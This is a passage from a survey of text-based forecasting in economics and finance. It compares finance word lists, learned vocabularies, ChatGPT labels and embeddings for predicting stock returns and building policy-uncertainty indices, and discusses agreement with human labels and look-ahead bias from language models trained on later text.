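*LLM-Powered CPI Prediction Inference with Online Text Time Series* (2025) scores posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, with BERT models trained on ChatGPT's labels. The training data run from January 2019 to September 2022, and the test covers the 15 months from October 2022 to December 2023, with benchmarks that include an autoregression and a random walk. If the true average gain were a fifth of the standard deviation of the monthly loss differences, the expected Diebold-Mariano statistic after 15 independent months would be 0.2 × √15,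 or about 0.8. Reaching 1.645, the one-sided 5% critical value, would take about 68 months.

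## Dictionaries and learned indices in forecasts of stock returns

Learned measures have mostly beaten the standard finance dictionary in studies of stock returns. The size of their lead depends on whether the task is to explain a price reaction as it happens, forecast the whole market or rank individual firms. The most accurate single method of ranking firms was a simple hybrid that sorts headlines into fixed categories and gives each category the average return that followed it in earlier years. Adding forecasts from embeddings improved its rankings slightly.

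### Why returns are a different test

Growth and inflation persist, so an autoregression already forecasts them fairly well. Returns barely persist. If last month's news showed that share prices would rise this month, investors would buy at once and push prices up before the month began. Forecasters therefore use a constant as the benchmark:

r(t+1) = α + ε(t+1)

Here r is the return in excess of the interest rate on a safe bond, and the forecast is the average of past excess returns. A constant is hard to beat as a forecast of returns, though it can be a weak benchmark for inflation.

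Only a small part of the variation in stock returns is predictable. Campbell and Thompson regard a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.5% as large enough to matter to investors. A forecaster needs roughly 6.2/R² independent observations for an 80% chance of detecting a predictor with a one-sided t-test at the 5% level. With an R² of 0.5%, that is about 1,240 months, or more than a century. The Clark-West test also had little power in simulated stock returns because the predictable part was so small.

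Individual firms provide far more data, since thousands of companies report results every quarter, but their returns are not independent because share prices tend to move together. One solution is to calculate a single statistic each day across all firms with news and treat each day as one observation. Twenty-two years of trading still provide about 5,500 observations.

### The Loughran-McDonald word lists

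Early studies of tone in financial text often counted negative words from the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, a general-purpose list. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, checked that list against 50,115 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008. They found that 73.8% of the words it counted as negative are not normally negative in finance, including "tax", "costs", "capital", "liability" and "vice", which usually referred to a vice-president.

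Most of these misreadings only add noise, but some identify an industry. "Mine" is the list's most common negative word in coal companies' reports, and "cancer" ranks tenth in those of drug companies. In the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, "mine" alone made up over a quarter of the negative count. In a regression on such a count, a bad year for mining shares could look like an effect of tone.

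To build a replacement, Loughran and McDonald examined every word that appeared in at least 5% of the reports, judged how companies would typically use it, and added its other forms. They listed 2,337 negative words and 353 positive ones, and made separate lists for uncertainty, litigation, and strong and weak modal words such as "must" and "might". They left out "increase" and "decrease", whose tone depends on whether the next word is "revenues" or "costs".

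They also decided against using returns to choose the words. Managers who knew which words moved prices would avoid them, and a long list is harder to avoid than a short one.

They then regressed each stock's return over the four days from the filing date, minus the market's return, on the share of negative words and several firm characteristics. The coefficient on the share of negative words had a t-statistic of −2.64 with the finance list and −1.35 with the Harvard list. Reports whose share of negative finance words was one standard deviation higher had returns about 0.11 percentage points lower.

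The finance list's advantage disappeared when Loughran and McDonald weighted the words by

(1 + log n) / (1 + log a) × log(N / d)

where n is the number of times the word appears in a report, a is the average count of the words in that report, N is the number of reports, and d is the number of reports containing the word. The last factor is about 0.1 for a word in 90% of the reports, such as "loss", and more than 8 for one in only ten reports. With these weights the t-statistics were −3.11 for the finance list and −3.16 for the Harvard list, because the weighting had shrunk the influence of common misread words such as "tax". A dictionary's performance therefore depends on its weights as well as its words, and a study that tests only raw counts may understate what the list can do.

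The word lists did not forecast later returns. Each year from 1997, Loughran and McDonald formed a portfolio that bought the firms with the fewest negative words and sold short those with the most. Its return over the next 12 months, adjusted for standard risk factors, was not significantly different from zero with either list or either weighting.

Loughran and McDonald still maintain their word lists and record the year they added or removed each word (*Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists*, 2024). Two studies that cite the same dictionary may therefore count different words.

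### Words chosen by price reactions

Jegadeesh and Wu (2013), in *Word power*, moved from fixed lists towards tuned ones by using market reactions to annual reports to measure the strength of words, mainly from the Loughran-McDonald lists. They found that positive words mattered as well as negative ones. Zheng Ke, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu later applied machine learning to news from the Dow Jones Newswires and the *Wall Street Journal* to predict returns after publication.

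García, Hu and Rohrer (2022), in *The colour of finance words*, let price reactions pick words from the whole vocabulary. They used transcripts of 85,530 earnings calls, the conference calls in which managers discuss results with analysts. The price reaction is the stock's return from the close before the call to the close two days after it, minus the market's return. The learning has four steps:

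1. Count the 16,384 most common words in each call.
2. Fit an *inverse regression*, a method from the statistician Matt Taddy. An ordinary regression would have to explain each return with thousands of word counts at once. The inverse version takes the words separately and estimates whether managers and analysts use each one more often in calls with better price reactions. A penalty sets weak relations to zero.
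3. Repeat this on 500 random subsets of 5,000 calls, and record each time whether the word came out positive, negative or neutral.
4. Subtract the percentage of negative results from the percentage of positive ones. Keep the word if the score is above 80 or below −80.

The repetition guards against words selected by chance, like some in Ardia and Bluteau's keyword search, because a chance relation is unlikely to recur in nearly every subset. When applied to all the calls, the procedure kept 75 positive and 94 negative words, of which 48 were also on the matching Loughran-McDonald lists.

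"Confident" is on Loughran and McDonald's positive list, but García and colleagues' procedure marked it as negative. One reason is that about 16% of its uses are in the phrase "remain confident", which tends to accompany falling prices. The procedure also marked "increase" as positive and "decrease" as negative, although Loughran and McDonald had considered both too ambiguous to include. García and colleagues ran the same procedure on pairs of words, because pairs can distinguish "best quarter" from "best estimate".

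For the out-of-sample test, García and colleagues chose the words using calls from 2006 to 2015 and scored the calls from 2016 to 2020. The table shows how much of the variation in price reactions each group of words explains, together with controls such as the earnings surprise. The last two columns give the change in return, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation increase in positive or negative words.

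| Words in the score | R² | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls only) | 1.7% | | |
| Loughran-McDonald only | 2.1% | 0.41 | −0.50 |
| Learned only | 4.6% | 0.98 | −1.37 |
| On both lists | 5.4% | 1.25 | −1.56 |
| Learned word pairs | 4.5% | 1.38 | −1.36 |

The comparison exaggerates the dictionary's weakness. The second row contains only the dictionary words that the procedure rejected on the training calls, while the words it accepted are in the fourth row, which has the highest R². A fairer test would compare the complete Loughran-McDonald list with the complete learned list. The table does show that price reactions can identify which dictionary words are worth keeping and find useful words that the dictionary lacks.

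García and colleagues also test their word lists on the return over the same days as the call, which a trader could not earn without knowing the transcript in advance, so the test is not a forecast. They estimated the regression coefficients on the 2016–2020 test calls, so only the choice of words is out of sample. Their lists are tuned to the immediate price reaction. In a forecast of next month's return, they would be learned indices but not indices tuned to the return being forecast.

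The learned words did carry over to *Wall Street Journal* articles, where R² was 1.0% for the words found only by the procedure and 0.7% for those found only in the dictionary. The dictionary words kept some explanatory power when the researchers included both groups. The test used words learned from all the calls up to 2020 and articles from 2000 to 2021, so it is evidence that the words work in another medium but weak evidence about later years.

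### Forecasting the whole market

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT and DeepSeek*, tested text measures as predictors of the US stock market. They had ChatGPT-3.5 label each of 84,535 front-page headlines and alerts from the *Wall Street Journal*, dated 1996 to 2022, as a sign that prices would rise, fall or neither. The good-news share is the percentage of a month's items that it labeled as signs of a rise.

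They computed similar shares with the Loughran-McDonald lists and with other language models, then regressed the next month's excess return on each share. The slopes are in percentage points per standard deviation of the good-news share.

| Method for labelling headlines | Slope | t-statistic | In-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.53 | 2.22 | 1.37% |
| ChatGPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.23% |
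| ChatGPT-4 | 0.37 | 1.56 | 0.66% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.00% |
| Loughran-McDonald lists | −0.23 | −0.87 | 0.27% |

The bad-news shares did not predict the next month's return with any of these methods.

Chen and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT extracts information that the word lists and smaller models miss. The slopes for ChatGPT-3.5 and the word lists differ by a fairly large 0.76, or about two standard errors if the two estimates were independent. The slopes for ChatGPT-3.5 and BERT differ by 0.21, which is less than the standard error of either, so these results don't show which forecasts better. The researchers also trained BERT poorly, on 240 hand-labelled headlines, most of which had no clear direction, and checked it on another 60. The news it classed as good included words such as "plummet" and made up a higher share in months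 when the market fell.

The out-of-sample test uses the first ten years for the initial estimation and makes 204 recursive forecasts, from January 2006 to December 2022. Forecasts based on ChatGPT's good-news share had an out-of-sample R² of 1.17% relative to the average past return, or an RMSE about 0.6% lower. The Clark-West statistic was 2.17, significant at the 5% level. The bad-news share had an R² of −2.55%. Averaging forecasts from 14 standard economic and financial predictors gave an R² of −0.41%, so even the good-news share's small gain is unusual.

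Chen and colleagues estimate that dividing savings between shares and safe bonds according to the good-news forecasts, rather than the average past return, would have been worth an extra risk-free 4.92% a year to an investor with moderate risk aversion. After trading costs of 0.5%, the gain would have been 3.55%. They report no out-of-sample R² or investment gain for the word lists.

The evidence is weaker than these gains suggest. By the earlier rule of thumb, reliably detecting a true R² of 1.17% would take about 530 months of data, but the test has only 204. Most of the gain came in 2008–2010 and 2021–2022, according to a plot of the cumulative difference in squared errors. In the full-sample regressions, the good-news share predicted returns only when economic activity was below its average over the previous five years.

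In another plot, ChatGPT's cumulative advantage over BERT rose sharply during the 2008 crisis and then stayed flat. The flat stretch means that the two forecasts were about equally accurate over that period, although Chen and colleagues interpret it as sustained outperformance.

### Ranking firms by the next day's return

Forecasts for individual firms serve a different purpose from forecasts of the market. An investor who can buy some stocks and sell others short needs to know which will do better, but doesn't need an accurate figure for either. Researchers therefore rank firms by forecast return, buy the top group, short the bottom group and measure the profit, in which general market movements largely cancel out.

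A forecast can rank firms well and still have a high squared error. Suppose firm A's expected return is +0.2% and firm B's is −0.2%, and a text model forecasts +2% and −2%. The ranking is correct, so a portfolio that buys A and shorts B earns 0.4% on average. But each forecast misses the expected return by 1.8 percentage points, whereas a forecast of zero would miss by only 0.2. This is an extreme example of a text model moving its forecasts in the right direction but too far.

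*The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) used Dow Jones headlines to rank firms, with out-of-sample forecasts for 2004 to 2025. The language models RoBERTa and Llama-2 turned each headline into an embedding. A ridge regression, tuned on earlier years' returns, then used the embedding to forecast the stock's return from one morning's opening price to the next.

He compared them with a much simpler method. The data provider, RavenPack, uses fixed language templates to sort headlines into 873 categories, such as analyst upgrades and insider sales. The forecast for a headline is the average next-day return after headlines in its category over the previous eight years, pulled towards the average of a broader group when the category has few headlines. A cruder version uses 38 broad subjects and ten pairs of direction words, such as "raise" and "cut". The rules' authors chose the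 vocabulary, and past returns determine only one number per category.

The table gives the average daily correlation between the ranking of forecasts and the ranking of returns, and the annualised Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its standard deviation. The portfolios buy the top tenth of firms and short the bottom tenth. "Equal" portfolios put the same amount into each stock, and "value" portfolios invest in proportion to each company's market value. Arrows show the effect of trading costs with full daily rebalancing.

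| Forecast | Rank correlation | Sharpe ratio, equal | Sharpe ratio, value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category average | 3.33% | 6.35 → 2.50 | 2.30 → −0.72 |
| Broad subject and direction | 2.88% | 6.36 → 2.27 | 2.04 → −0.97 |
| Llama-2 embeddings | 2.67% | 4.97 → 1.24 | 1.90 → −0.70 |
| RoBERTa embeddings | 2.41% | 4.92 → 0.79 | 1.21 → −1.58 |
| Loughran-McDonald lists | 1.08% | 2.11 → −1.42 | 0.40 → −2.63 |

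The embeddings clearly beat the Loughran-McDonald lists, and the category averages beat the embeddings. Even the lists' correlation of 1.08% has a t-statistic of 12.45, although it corresponds to an R² of only about 0.01%. ChatGPT's good-news share had a far higher R² for the market but a Clark-West statistic of only 2.17, which shows how much the larger number of observations in the test of the lists matters.

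Tone predicts later returns poorly because the price has already reacted to it. Shares initially rose 2.31% on analyst upgrades and gained another 0.27% over the next ten days. They initially rose 0.93% on reports of higher earnings but then lost 0.20%. A dictionary of positive words scores both kinds of headline as positive, and a word list learned from immediate reactions might too. The category method can learn that upgrades precede further gains and reports of higher earnings precede losses.

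He also ran a test close to the nested comparisons used for GDP and inflation, by adding an embedding forecast to the category average:

| Forecast | Rank correlation | Sharpe ratio, equal, before costs | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category average | 3.33% | 6.35 | 0.088% |
| With RoBERTa | 3.39% | 6.92 | 0.090% |
| With Llama-2 | 3.54% | 6.83 | 0.079% |

The embeddings significantly improved the ranking and the equal-weighted Sharpe ratio, but neither model significantly changed the squared error. The test of squared errors has no Clark-West correction, so it may understate what the embeddings add. Most studies of firm-level returns report no nested test of squared errors, so their results are hard to compare with those for output and inflation.

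### Trading costs and fading signals

The trading costs in He's paper are modest, at 0.1% of the amount traded and 0.2% for the smallest firms, but the portfolios change almost completely from day to day. With full daily rebalancing, costs removed about 60% of the category portfolio's equal-weighted Sharpe ratio and made the Loughran-McDonald portfolio lose money. Moving only halfway to the new portfolio each day raised the category portfolio's ratio after costs from 2.50 to 2.79 and Llama-2's from 1.24 to 1.48. All the value-weighted portfolios in the table still lost money, because the predictable returns are mostly in small stocks. The smallest firms' prices kept drifting for about 20 trading days after the news, compared with two days or less for large firms.

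He also found that both the embedding and the category forecasts generally became less accurate between 2004 and 2025. The category averages are re-estimated every year, so outdated weights are unlikely to be the main cause. Faster trading on news is a plausible explanation, but he did not test it.

There is less evidence that a method stops working once it is published. Chen and colleagues suggest that wide use of the Loughran-McDonald lists since 2011 may have reduced their power to predict the market. But in Loughran and McDonald's own test, on data from before publication, portfolios based on the lists did not earn a significant return. Chen and colleagues also attribute a decline in ChatGPT's accuracy in 2022 to the spread of language models. However, ChatGPT became public only in November of that year, and a weekly version of the good-news forecast continued to predict returns better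 than their past average through 2023.

Dictionaries could also lose predictive power if managers learn to avoid the listed words, which is why Loughran and McDonald preferred a long list. García and colleagues' list of 169 words is much easier to avoid, and their test ends in 2020, before the list was published in a journal.

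## Agreement with human readers

Economists can also judge an index by how closely it matches people's reading of the same articles. Language models match readers better than the keyword rule behind the EPU index does, and they find nearly twice as many of the articles that trained readers marked as relevant. But closer agreement need not improve forecasts, because a regression can correct for a rule that always misses the same share of articles. In a Belgian study, a learned index matched people's reading far better than keywords did, but its forecasting gains were small and came mostly from one crisis.

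### How far readers agree with each other

Most of this research uses the labels from the audit Baker and colleagues ran to choose their policy terms. Each student reader practised on at least 100 articles, followed a 65-page guide and met the researchers weekly. The researchers gave them only articles that contained both an economy word and an uncertainty word. Only 0.5% of articles in the ten newspapers contain both, so readers of a random sample would have spent nearly all their time on irrelevant articles.

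The audit can therefore test the policy terms but not the other two groups. For example, an article reporting that it is "unclear" whether the government will subsidise hiring could not have entered the audit unless it also used "uncertain" or "uncertainty".

In *Uncertainty over Uncertainty*, Keith, O'Connor and colleagues (2020) examined the 2,150 articles that more than one student had labelled. Pairs of students agreed 80% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60. Among the nine students who labelled the most articles, the share marked as relevant ranged from 33% to 46%.

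Keith and colleagues asked ten analysts and doctoral students to relabel 37 of the articles, to find out whether the articles or the original students caused the disagreement. The new labels matched the old ones 70% of the time where the original readers had been unanimous and 50% of the time where they had split. Keith and colleagues conclude that some articles are ambiguous, such as an opinion piece urging approval of a merger between AT&T and T-Mobile, which implies that the decision was uncertain but never states this. The experiment is small, and the new readers agreed with each other about as often on the articles that had split the original readers (65%) as on those that had not (68%), which weakens the conclusion.

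### Language models against the keyword rule

*Recall* is the share of relevant articles that a rule finds, and *precision* is the share of the articles it flags that are relevant. If 100 articles are relevant and a rule flags 60, of which 45 are relevant, its recall is 45% and its precision is 75%. Flagging more articles can raise a rule's recall, but it usually lowers its precision.

Hartley fine-tuned several language models on 70% of 10,393 audited articles, used 20% to choose the settings and tested on the remaining 10%. In a second test, Hartley trained the models on articles up to 2005 and tested them on articles from 2006 to 2012. The table shows the two best models, Longformer and Llama 3.1. The last column gives the share of irrelevant articles that each method flagged.

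| Method | Test articles | Precision | Recall | Irrelevant articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | All, 1900–2012 | about 64% | 45% | about 20% |
| Longformer | Random 10% | 72% | 82% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 | Random 10% | 77% | 79% | 22% |
| Longformer | 2006–2012 | 71% | 85% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2006–2012 | 75% | 79% | 17% |

The keyword rule's precision of about 64% is an estimate. It is based on the rule's recall and on the best models scoring 46% higher on F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), both reported in Hartley. The last column is calculated from the other figures and the number of relevant articles.

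Longformer found far more relevant articles than the keyword rule but also flagged more irrelevant ones. Llama 3.1 kept false flags close to the keyword rule's level. Llama 3.1's accuracy on the random test articles was 78%, nearly the rate at which two students agreed with each other, so there may be little room to improve on these labels. Most of the gain over the keyword rule came from articles the students were certain about, where Longformer misclassified 18% and the keyword rule 38%, compared with 37% and 42% where the students were unsure.

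The gap between keywords and a learned classifier was much smaller in Keith and colleagues' test. They trained a logistic regression on word counts from 1,844 articles and tested it on 687 later ones, from 2007 to 2012. The classifier had 72% recall and 69% precision, compared with 69% and 61% for the keywords. The keywords' recall was much higher than in Hartley's test, which may be because Keith and colleagues' list included variants such as "regulatory" and "congressional" and their articles began in 1985 instead of 1900.

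Hartley also turned the labels into quarterly indices. For 2006 to 2012, the keyword index had a correlation of 0.24 with the index built from the students' labels. Indices from models trained on earlier articles had correlations of 0.70 to 0.78 with it. Baker and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.86 between their own human and keyword indices for 1985 to 2012. Hartley's correlation for the keyword index is probably lower because Hartley measured shares within the audit sample, which leave out changes in how many articles mention the economy and uncertainty at all. Those changes would move a human index and a keyword index together.

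### Labels from models without human examples

*Beyond Keywords* (Trust, 2026) tested whether language models could label the same articles without learning from the students. Trust gave five open models, the largest with 24 billion parameters, one prompt based on the audit guidelines, then combined their answers in several ways. Cohen's kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, measures agreement beyond chance, here between the model's labels and the students'.

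| Source of labels | Kappa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five models | −0.01 | 55% |
| Best single model | 0.35 | 71% |
| Data programming | 0.42 | 72% |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.48 | 75% |
| RoBERTa trained on the data-programming labels | | 73% |
| BERT trained on the students' labels | | 76% |

Dawid-Skene and data programming estimate each model's reliability from how the models agree with one another, without using the correct answers. The best combined labels were nearly as accurate as a model trained on human labels, which would make it much cheaper to build an index for a new country or period. Oddly, the majority vote did worse than four of the five models alone, and two models of different sizes have identical scores in every column, which suggests an error. The models are small by current standards, and stronger ones would probably agree with the students more often.

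### Why constant errors do no harm

Suppose a share S of a month's articles is truly relevant. A rule catches a share r of them, which is its recall, and wrongly flags a share w of the rest. The index is then

index = r·S + w·(1 − S) = w + (r − w)·S

If r and w are constant, the index is a linear function of S. With r = 0.5 and w = 0.01, a rise in S from 2% to 4% moves the index from 1.98% to 2.96%. The rule misses half of the relevant articles, and the index rises by 0.98 percentage points instead of 2.

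A regression corrects for both errors. If the true relation is y = α + β·S, the regression on the index is

y = [α − β·w/(r − w)] + [β/(r − w)]·index

The constant absorbs w, and the slope grows to make up for the missed articles. If growth falls by 0.3 percentage points for each point of S, a forecaster with perfect labels would respond to a 2-point rise in S by lowering the forecast by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points. A forecaster with the keyword index would estimate a slope of −0.3/0.49, or about −0.61, and lower the forecast by 0.61 × 0.98, also 0.6 points. Raising recall to 80% would change the slope again but leave the forecast the same.

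Precision is a poor guide here because it changes with S even when the rule's error rates do not. In the example, it rises from 51% to 68% when S rises from 2% to 4%.

Classifying articles more accurately can still help by reducing random error. A keyword rule with r = 0.5 catches half of the relevant articles on average, but the share varies by month. For a newspaper with 4,000 articles a month and S at 2%, this variation gives the keyword estimate of S a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. A classifier with r = 0.8 and w = 0.005 would cut the error to about 0.2 points. Averaging ten newspapers would cut the keyword rule's error to about 0.12 points if their errors were independent, so more accurate classification matters most when the forecaster has few articles.

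### When the vocabulary drifts

The correction fails if r or w changes after the forecaster estimates the regression. For example, r would fall if journalists started to write "unclear" or "volatile" instead of "uncertain". The last column of this table gives the value of S that a forecaster would infer by assuming that r is still 0.5 and w still 0.01.

| True S | r | w | Index | Inferred S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
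| 2% | 0.50 | 0.010 | 1.98% | 2.0% |
| 4% | 0.50 | 0.010 | 2.96% | 4.0% |
| 4% | 0.40 | 0.010 | 2.56% | 3.2% |
| 4% | 0.25 | 0.010 | 1.96% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.015 | 2.47% | 3.0% |

In the third row, the forecast of growth is too high by about a quarter of a percentage point. In the fourth, S doubles, but the fall in r hides it. The index is sensitive to false flags because irrelevant articles vastly outnumber relevant ones. In the last row, raising w by half a percentage point has the same effect as a 50% rise in S.

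Re-estimating on a rolling window lets the slope adapt to slow drift. Using monthly changes in the index also helps, because slow drift barely affects them. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.4 over ten years while S is 4%, the index loses only about 0.003 percentage points a month. Neither method works against a sudden change in vocabulary.

The evidence on real drift is mixed. Baker and colleagues found that the gap between their human and keyword indices was uncorrelated with GDP growth and with the level of the index, which is close to what the constant-error argument requires. Their wider list of economy words gave similar results to the short list in recent decades but seemed to work better in the early twentieth century. In Keith and colleagues' samples, the keywords' recall was nearly constant, at 67% up to 2007 and 69% afterwards. But the keywords' precision and accuracy imply that they flagged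 about 37% of irrelevant articles in the earlier period and 29% in the later one. That would raise r − w from 0.30 to 0.40, so a slope estimated on the earlier years would be about a third too large in the later ones.

Names in a keyword list go out of date quickly. The list for monetary policy uncertainty in Hartley's appendix includes Volcker, Greenspan and Bernanke but no later chair of the Federal Reserve. The effect is probably small because the list also contains "the Fed".

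A learned classifier has a different problem outside the audit sample. When Keith and colleagues ran theirs on the whole *New York Times* archive, it labelled about 20% of articles as relevant, which is far too many, probably because it had learned only from articles that mentioned the economy and uncertainty. With w near 0.2, small changes in the false-flag rate would hide any real movement in S. Hartley found a similar effect when averaging probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. Averaging probabilities matched the students best in the audit sample, but in a large archive the small probabilities on irrelevant articles add up.

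If two indices measured the same S with constant error rates, they would be almost perfectly correlated, apart from random error. Keith and colleagues' classifier and keyword indices had a correlation of only 0.38. Random error in a single newspaper must partly explain why the correlation was so low, but the error rates of at least one index probably varied too.

Human labels are therefore good evidence about whether an index measures its subject, and new labels every few years would show whether r and w have changed. They don't show whether the subject helps predict inflation or output.

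### From better reading to better forecasts

None of these studies compared out-of-sample forecasts from the keyword rule and the better classifier. Tobback, Naudts and colleagues (2016) made that comparison in *Belgian economic policy uncertainty index*, using about 210,000 Flemish news articles published since 2000. They trained a support vector machine, which here gives each word a weight, on 900 hand-labelled articles. On 100 other articles, the classifier found 68% of the relevant ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, while the keyword rule found 21% and wrongly flagged 3%.

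The researchers then forecast ten economic and financial variables up to three months ahead. They compared a regression on a constant alone with one that added the monthly change in one index, using rolling windows of 20 and 72 months, and tested the differences with Clark and McCracken's bootstrap. The keyword index never improved the forecasts significantly. The learned index did so for four variables: the Belgian government bond yield, its spread over the German yield, the price of insurance against a Belgian default, and consumer confidence. The largest gain was a 10% lower RMSE for the bond yield one month ahead with the short window, but it disappeared with the long window. The other significant gains were below 4%.

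For those four variables, 14 of the 60 published tests of the learned index have p-values below 0.10. If the other six variables went through the same tests with no p-values below 0.10, the total is 14 of about 168, or 8%, no more than chance would produce. Thirteen of the 14 concern the three bond-market variables, and most come from samples that start in 2008, so they may reflect a real effect limited to the euro area debt crisis.

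Better recall may also explain little of the learned index's advantage. Tobback and colleagues labelled an article as relevant only if it concerned Belgium or the euro area, while the keyword rule also counted articles about uncertainty in China or the United States. The words with the largest weights included "ECB", "Greek" and the names of Belgian politicians, so the index partly measures coverage of the debt crisis. The classifier learned those words from articles from the whole period, including the crisis years on which the researchers then tested the index's forecasts.

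## Information from the future in text-based forecasts

Look-ahead bias is a gain in measured accuracy that comes from information nobody had at the forecast date. A text index can have this bias even when the forecaster estimates every regression on past data, because the words, weights or language model behind the index may date from years later. Most sources of the bias affect learned indices more than dictionaries, so it tends to favour learned indices when the two are compared. In one controlled test on news headlines, a language model trained on later text predicted next-day stock returns about 17% more strongly than versions trained only on earlier text.

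### Why the forecast tests miss it

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, describe a contaminated forecast as an honest forecast plus a share of a shock that has not happened yet:

forecast = honest forecast + κ·ε

ε is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. The leaked share κ is how much of the outcome a model has stored multiplied by how strongly the stored outcome affects its forecasts. The remaining error is (1 − κ)·ε, so the MSPE is multiplied by (1 − κ)². A leak of κ = 0.1 lowers the MSPE by 19% without any forecasting skill.

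The Clark-West test can't correct for leaked future information. Its statistic averages c = 2·e1·(f2 − f1), where e1 is the benchmark's error and f2 − f1 is the text model's revision to the benchmark forecast. Under the null, this average is about zero only because the revision uses nothing from after the forecast date. Suppose e1 has a variance of 1, and each revision is one tenth of e1 plus unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The text holds no real information, yet the text model's MSPE is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, against 1 for the benchmark. The average of c is 0.2, which gives a t-statistic of about 3.3 with 120 one-step forecasts and about 4.7 with 240, so more data make the false result look more convincing.

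Tests of nested models can't detect information from the future, because they use only the two forecasts and the outcomes. An index that predicted equally well without a leak would give the same result. The Diebold-Mariano and Giacomini-White tests and the Reality Check use the same inputs, so they can't detect a leak either. A bootstrap doesn't help, because its artificial histories lack the leaked link between text and target, which makes the real statistic look significant. To find a leak, a forecaster needs outside evidence, such as the date a word list was written or a second version of the model trained without the later text.

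### Vocabulary, topics and weights from the whole sample

In the 2019 draft of their British study, Turrell and colleagues list common errors in text-based forecasting. One occurs before any forecasting starts, when researchers use the whole archive to decide which words are too rare or too common to keep. Suppose an archive holds 500,000 articles and the researcher keeps words that appear in at least 0.1% of them. "Sub-prime" passes if it appears in 3,000 articles, nearly all from 2007 onward. But if only 30 of the 290,000 articles up to the end of 2006 contain it, a forecaster at that date would have dropped it. A filter that used only past articles would have added the word later, once it became common enough. Ardia and Bluteau's keyword search also took its vocabulary from the whole sample.

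Topic models raise the same problem on a larger scale. A model estimated on every article can form a topic from words specific to a single crisis, and the researcher then measures that topic in articles from before the crisis. Re-estimating the topics at each date would prevent this, but the new topics may not match the old ones, which leaves no continuous series to use in a regression. Turrell and colleagues excluded topic models partly for this reason.

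The simplest error on the list is to normalise an index with a mean and standard deviation calculated from the whole sample. This does not change the forecasts from a least-squares regression on a single index, because the estimated constant and slope adjust. It does matter for methods that penalise large coefficients, such as ridge regression, because the scale of each word count determines how heavily the penalty falls on it. It also matters when an index combines several sources. The EPU index scales each newspaper's series using data up to 2009, so the index value for 1995 depends on how much each series varied in later years.

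Word weights can also leak future information. Schemes that give rare words more weight count the documents that contain each word, and researchers usually count over the whole archive. Turrell and colleagues instead counted only articles published on the same day. Loughran and McDonald's weights for annual reports also use document counts, so a forecaster who adopts them should count only the reports filed by the forecast date.

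### Keyword lists written with hindsight

Fixed dictionaries can also contain information from the future if their terms are chosen with hindsight. Turrell and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts "dodd-frank", the name of the US banking law passed in 2010, and "bank stress test". Such an index would closely follow the aftermath of the financial crisis, but nobody could have written the list before the crisis. *Cutting through Complexity* (2025) similarly notes that counting "financial crisis" would give a misleading impression of how well text forecasts 2007 to 2009.

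The financial stability dictionary in the British study dates from 2017, near the end of the sample. Turrell and colleagues judged the risk of hindsight low because the list has no proper nouns and is mostly general words such as "sluggish". They were more concerned that much of the variation in their data came from the financial crisis, which a dictionary of financial stress is naturally suited to pick up.

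Checking for proper nouns is quick, but it doesn't catch every case. The keywords of the EMV index are ordinary words, but they were chosen using the years 1990 to 2015, so a forecasting test within that period would rely on data from after the forecast date. A test that starts in 2019 would avoid this problem. The Loughran-McDonald lists are easier to handle because their entries are dated, which lets a forecaster rebuild the list that existed at any date since 2011.

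### Revised instead of first-release data

A forecaster who uses today's figures for past GDP gives every model information that no one had at the time. Suppose the statistical agency first estimated a quarter's growth at 0.8% and later cut it to −0.5%. Newspapers may have reported closures and lay-offs while the official figure still showed growth. If the benchmark model includes the revised figure, it already reflects the downturn and the news appears to add little, whereas a test using the first estimate would show that the news gave an earlier warning.

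Unlike the other routes, this error probably puts both tuned indices and fixed dictionaries at a disadvantage. A tuned index may recover some of the loss, because its search also uses the revised target. Forecasters can avoid the error by using the figures as published at each date, as Barbaglia and colleagues did in their US forecasts.

First-release data are only a partial remedy when the forecaster is a language model, because the researcher cannot control which figures the model has stored. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) puts first-release figures in its prompts, but it cites research by Crane and colleagues which found that models asked for past US GDP growth return a mix of early and revised figures.

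### Language models trained on later text

Language models are trained on text that includes accounts of how events turned out. In July 2020 Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Gao and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data runs to December 2023, only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date, and asked whether the share price went up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If a researcher shows the same model a headline about the loan and asks whether it was good news for the shares, the answer may come from the memorized outcome rather than the headline.

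Embeddings can also contain information from the future, though this is harder to see because they make no explicit forecast. In *Transformer-based CoVaR*, Chen, Boot and colleagues (2026) used an embedding model from 2025 to measure risk at eight large US banks from Reuters news of 2006 to 2013. They point out that a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crisis may give similar embeddings to articles about different banks, even articles from before the crisis, when the banks were operating normally. The Swiss index NEOS could have a similar problem because it relies on recent language models, although it uses them only to separate good economic news from bad.

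*Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* offers indirect evidence that information from the future can enter text-based scores, using different sentiment measures of the same Canadian articles. Its interest-rate regressions use earlier sentiment scores as instruments, which is valid only if those scores are unrelated to later shocks. Only the generative models' scores failed the checks of this condition. The researchers attribute the failure to training data that overlap the sample, though such checks can fail for other reasons.

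### Which index each route favours

| Route | Fixed dictionary | Learned or tuned index | Likely effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary or topics from the whole sample | Not affected | Affected | Favours the learned index |
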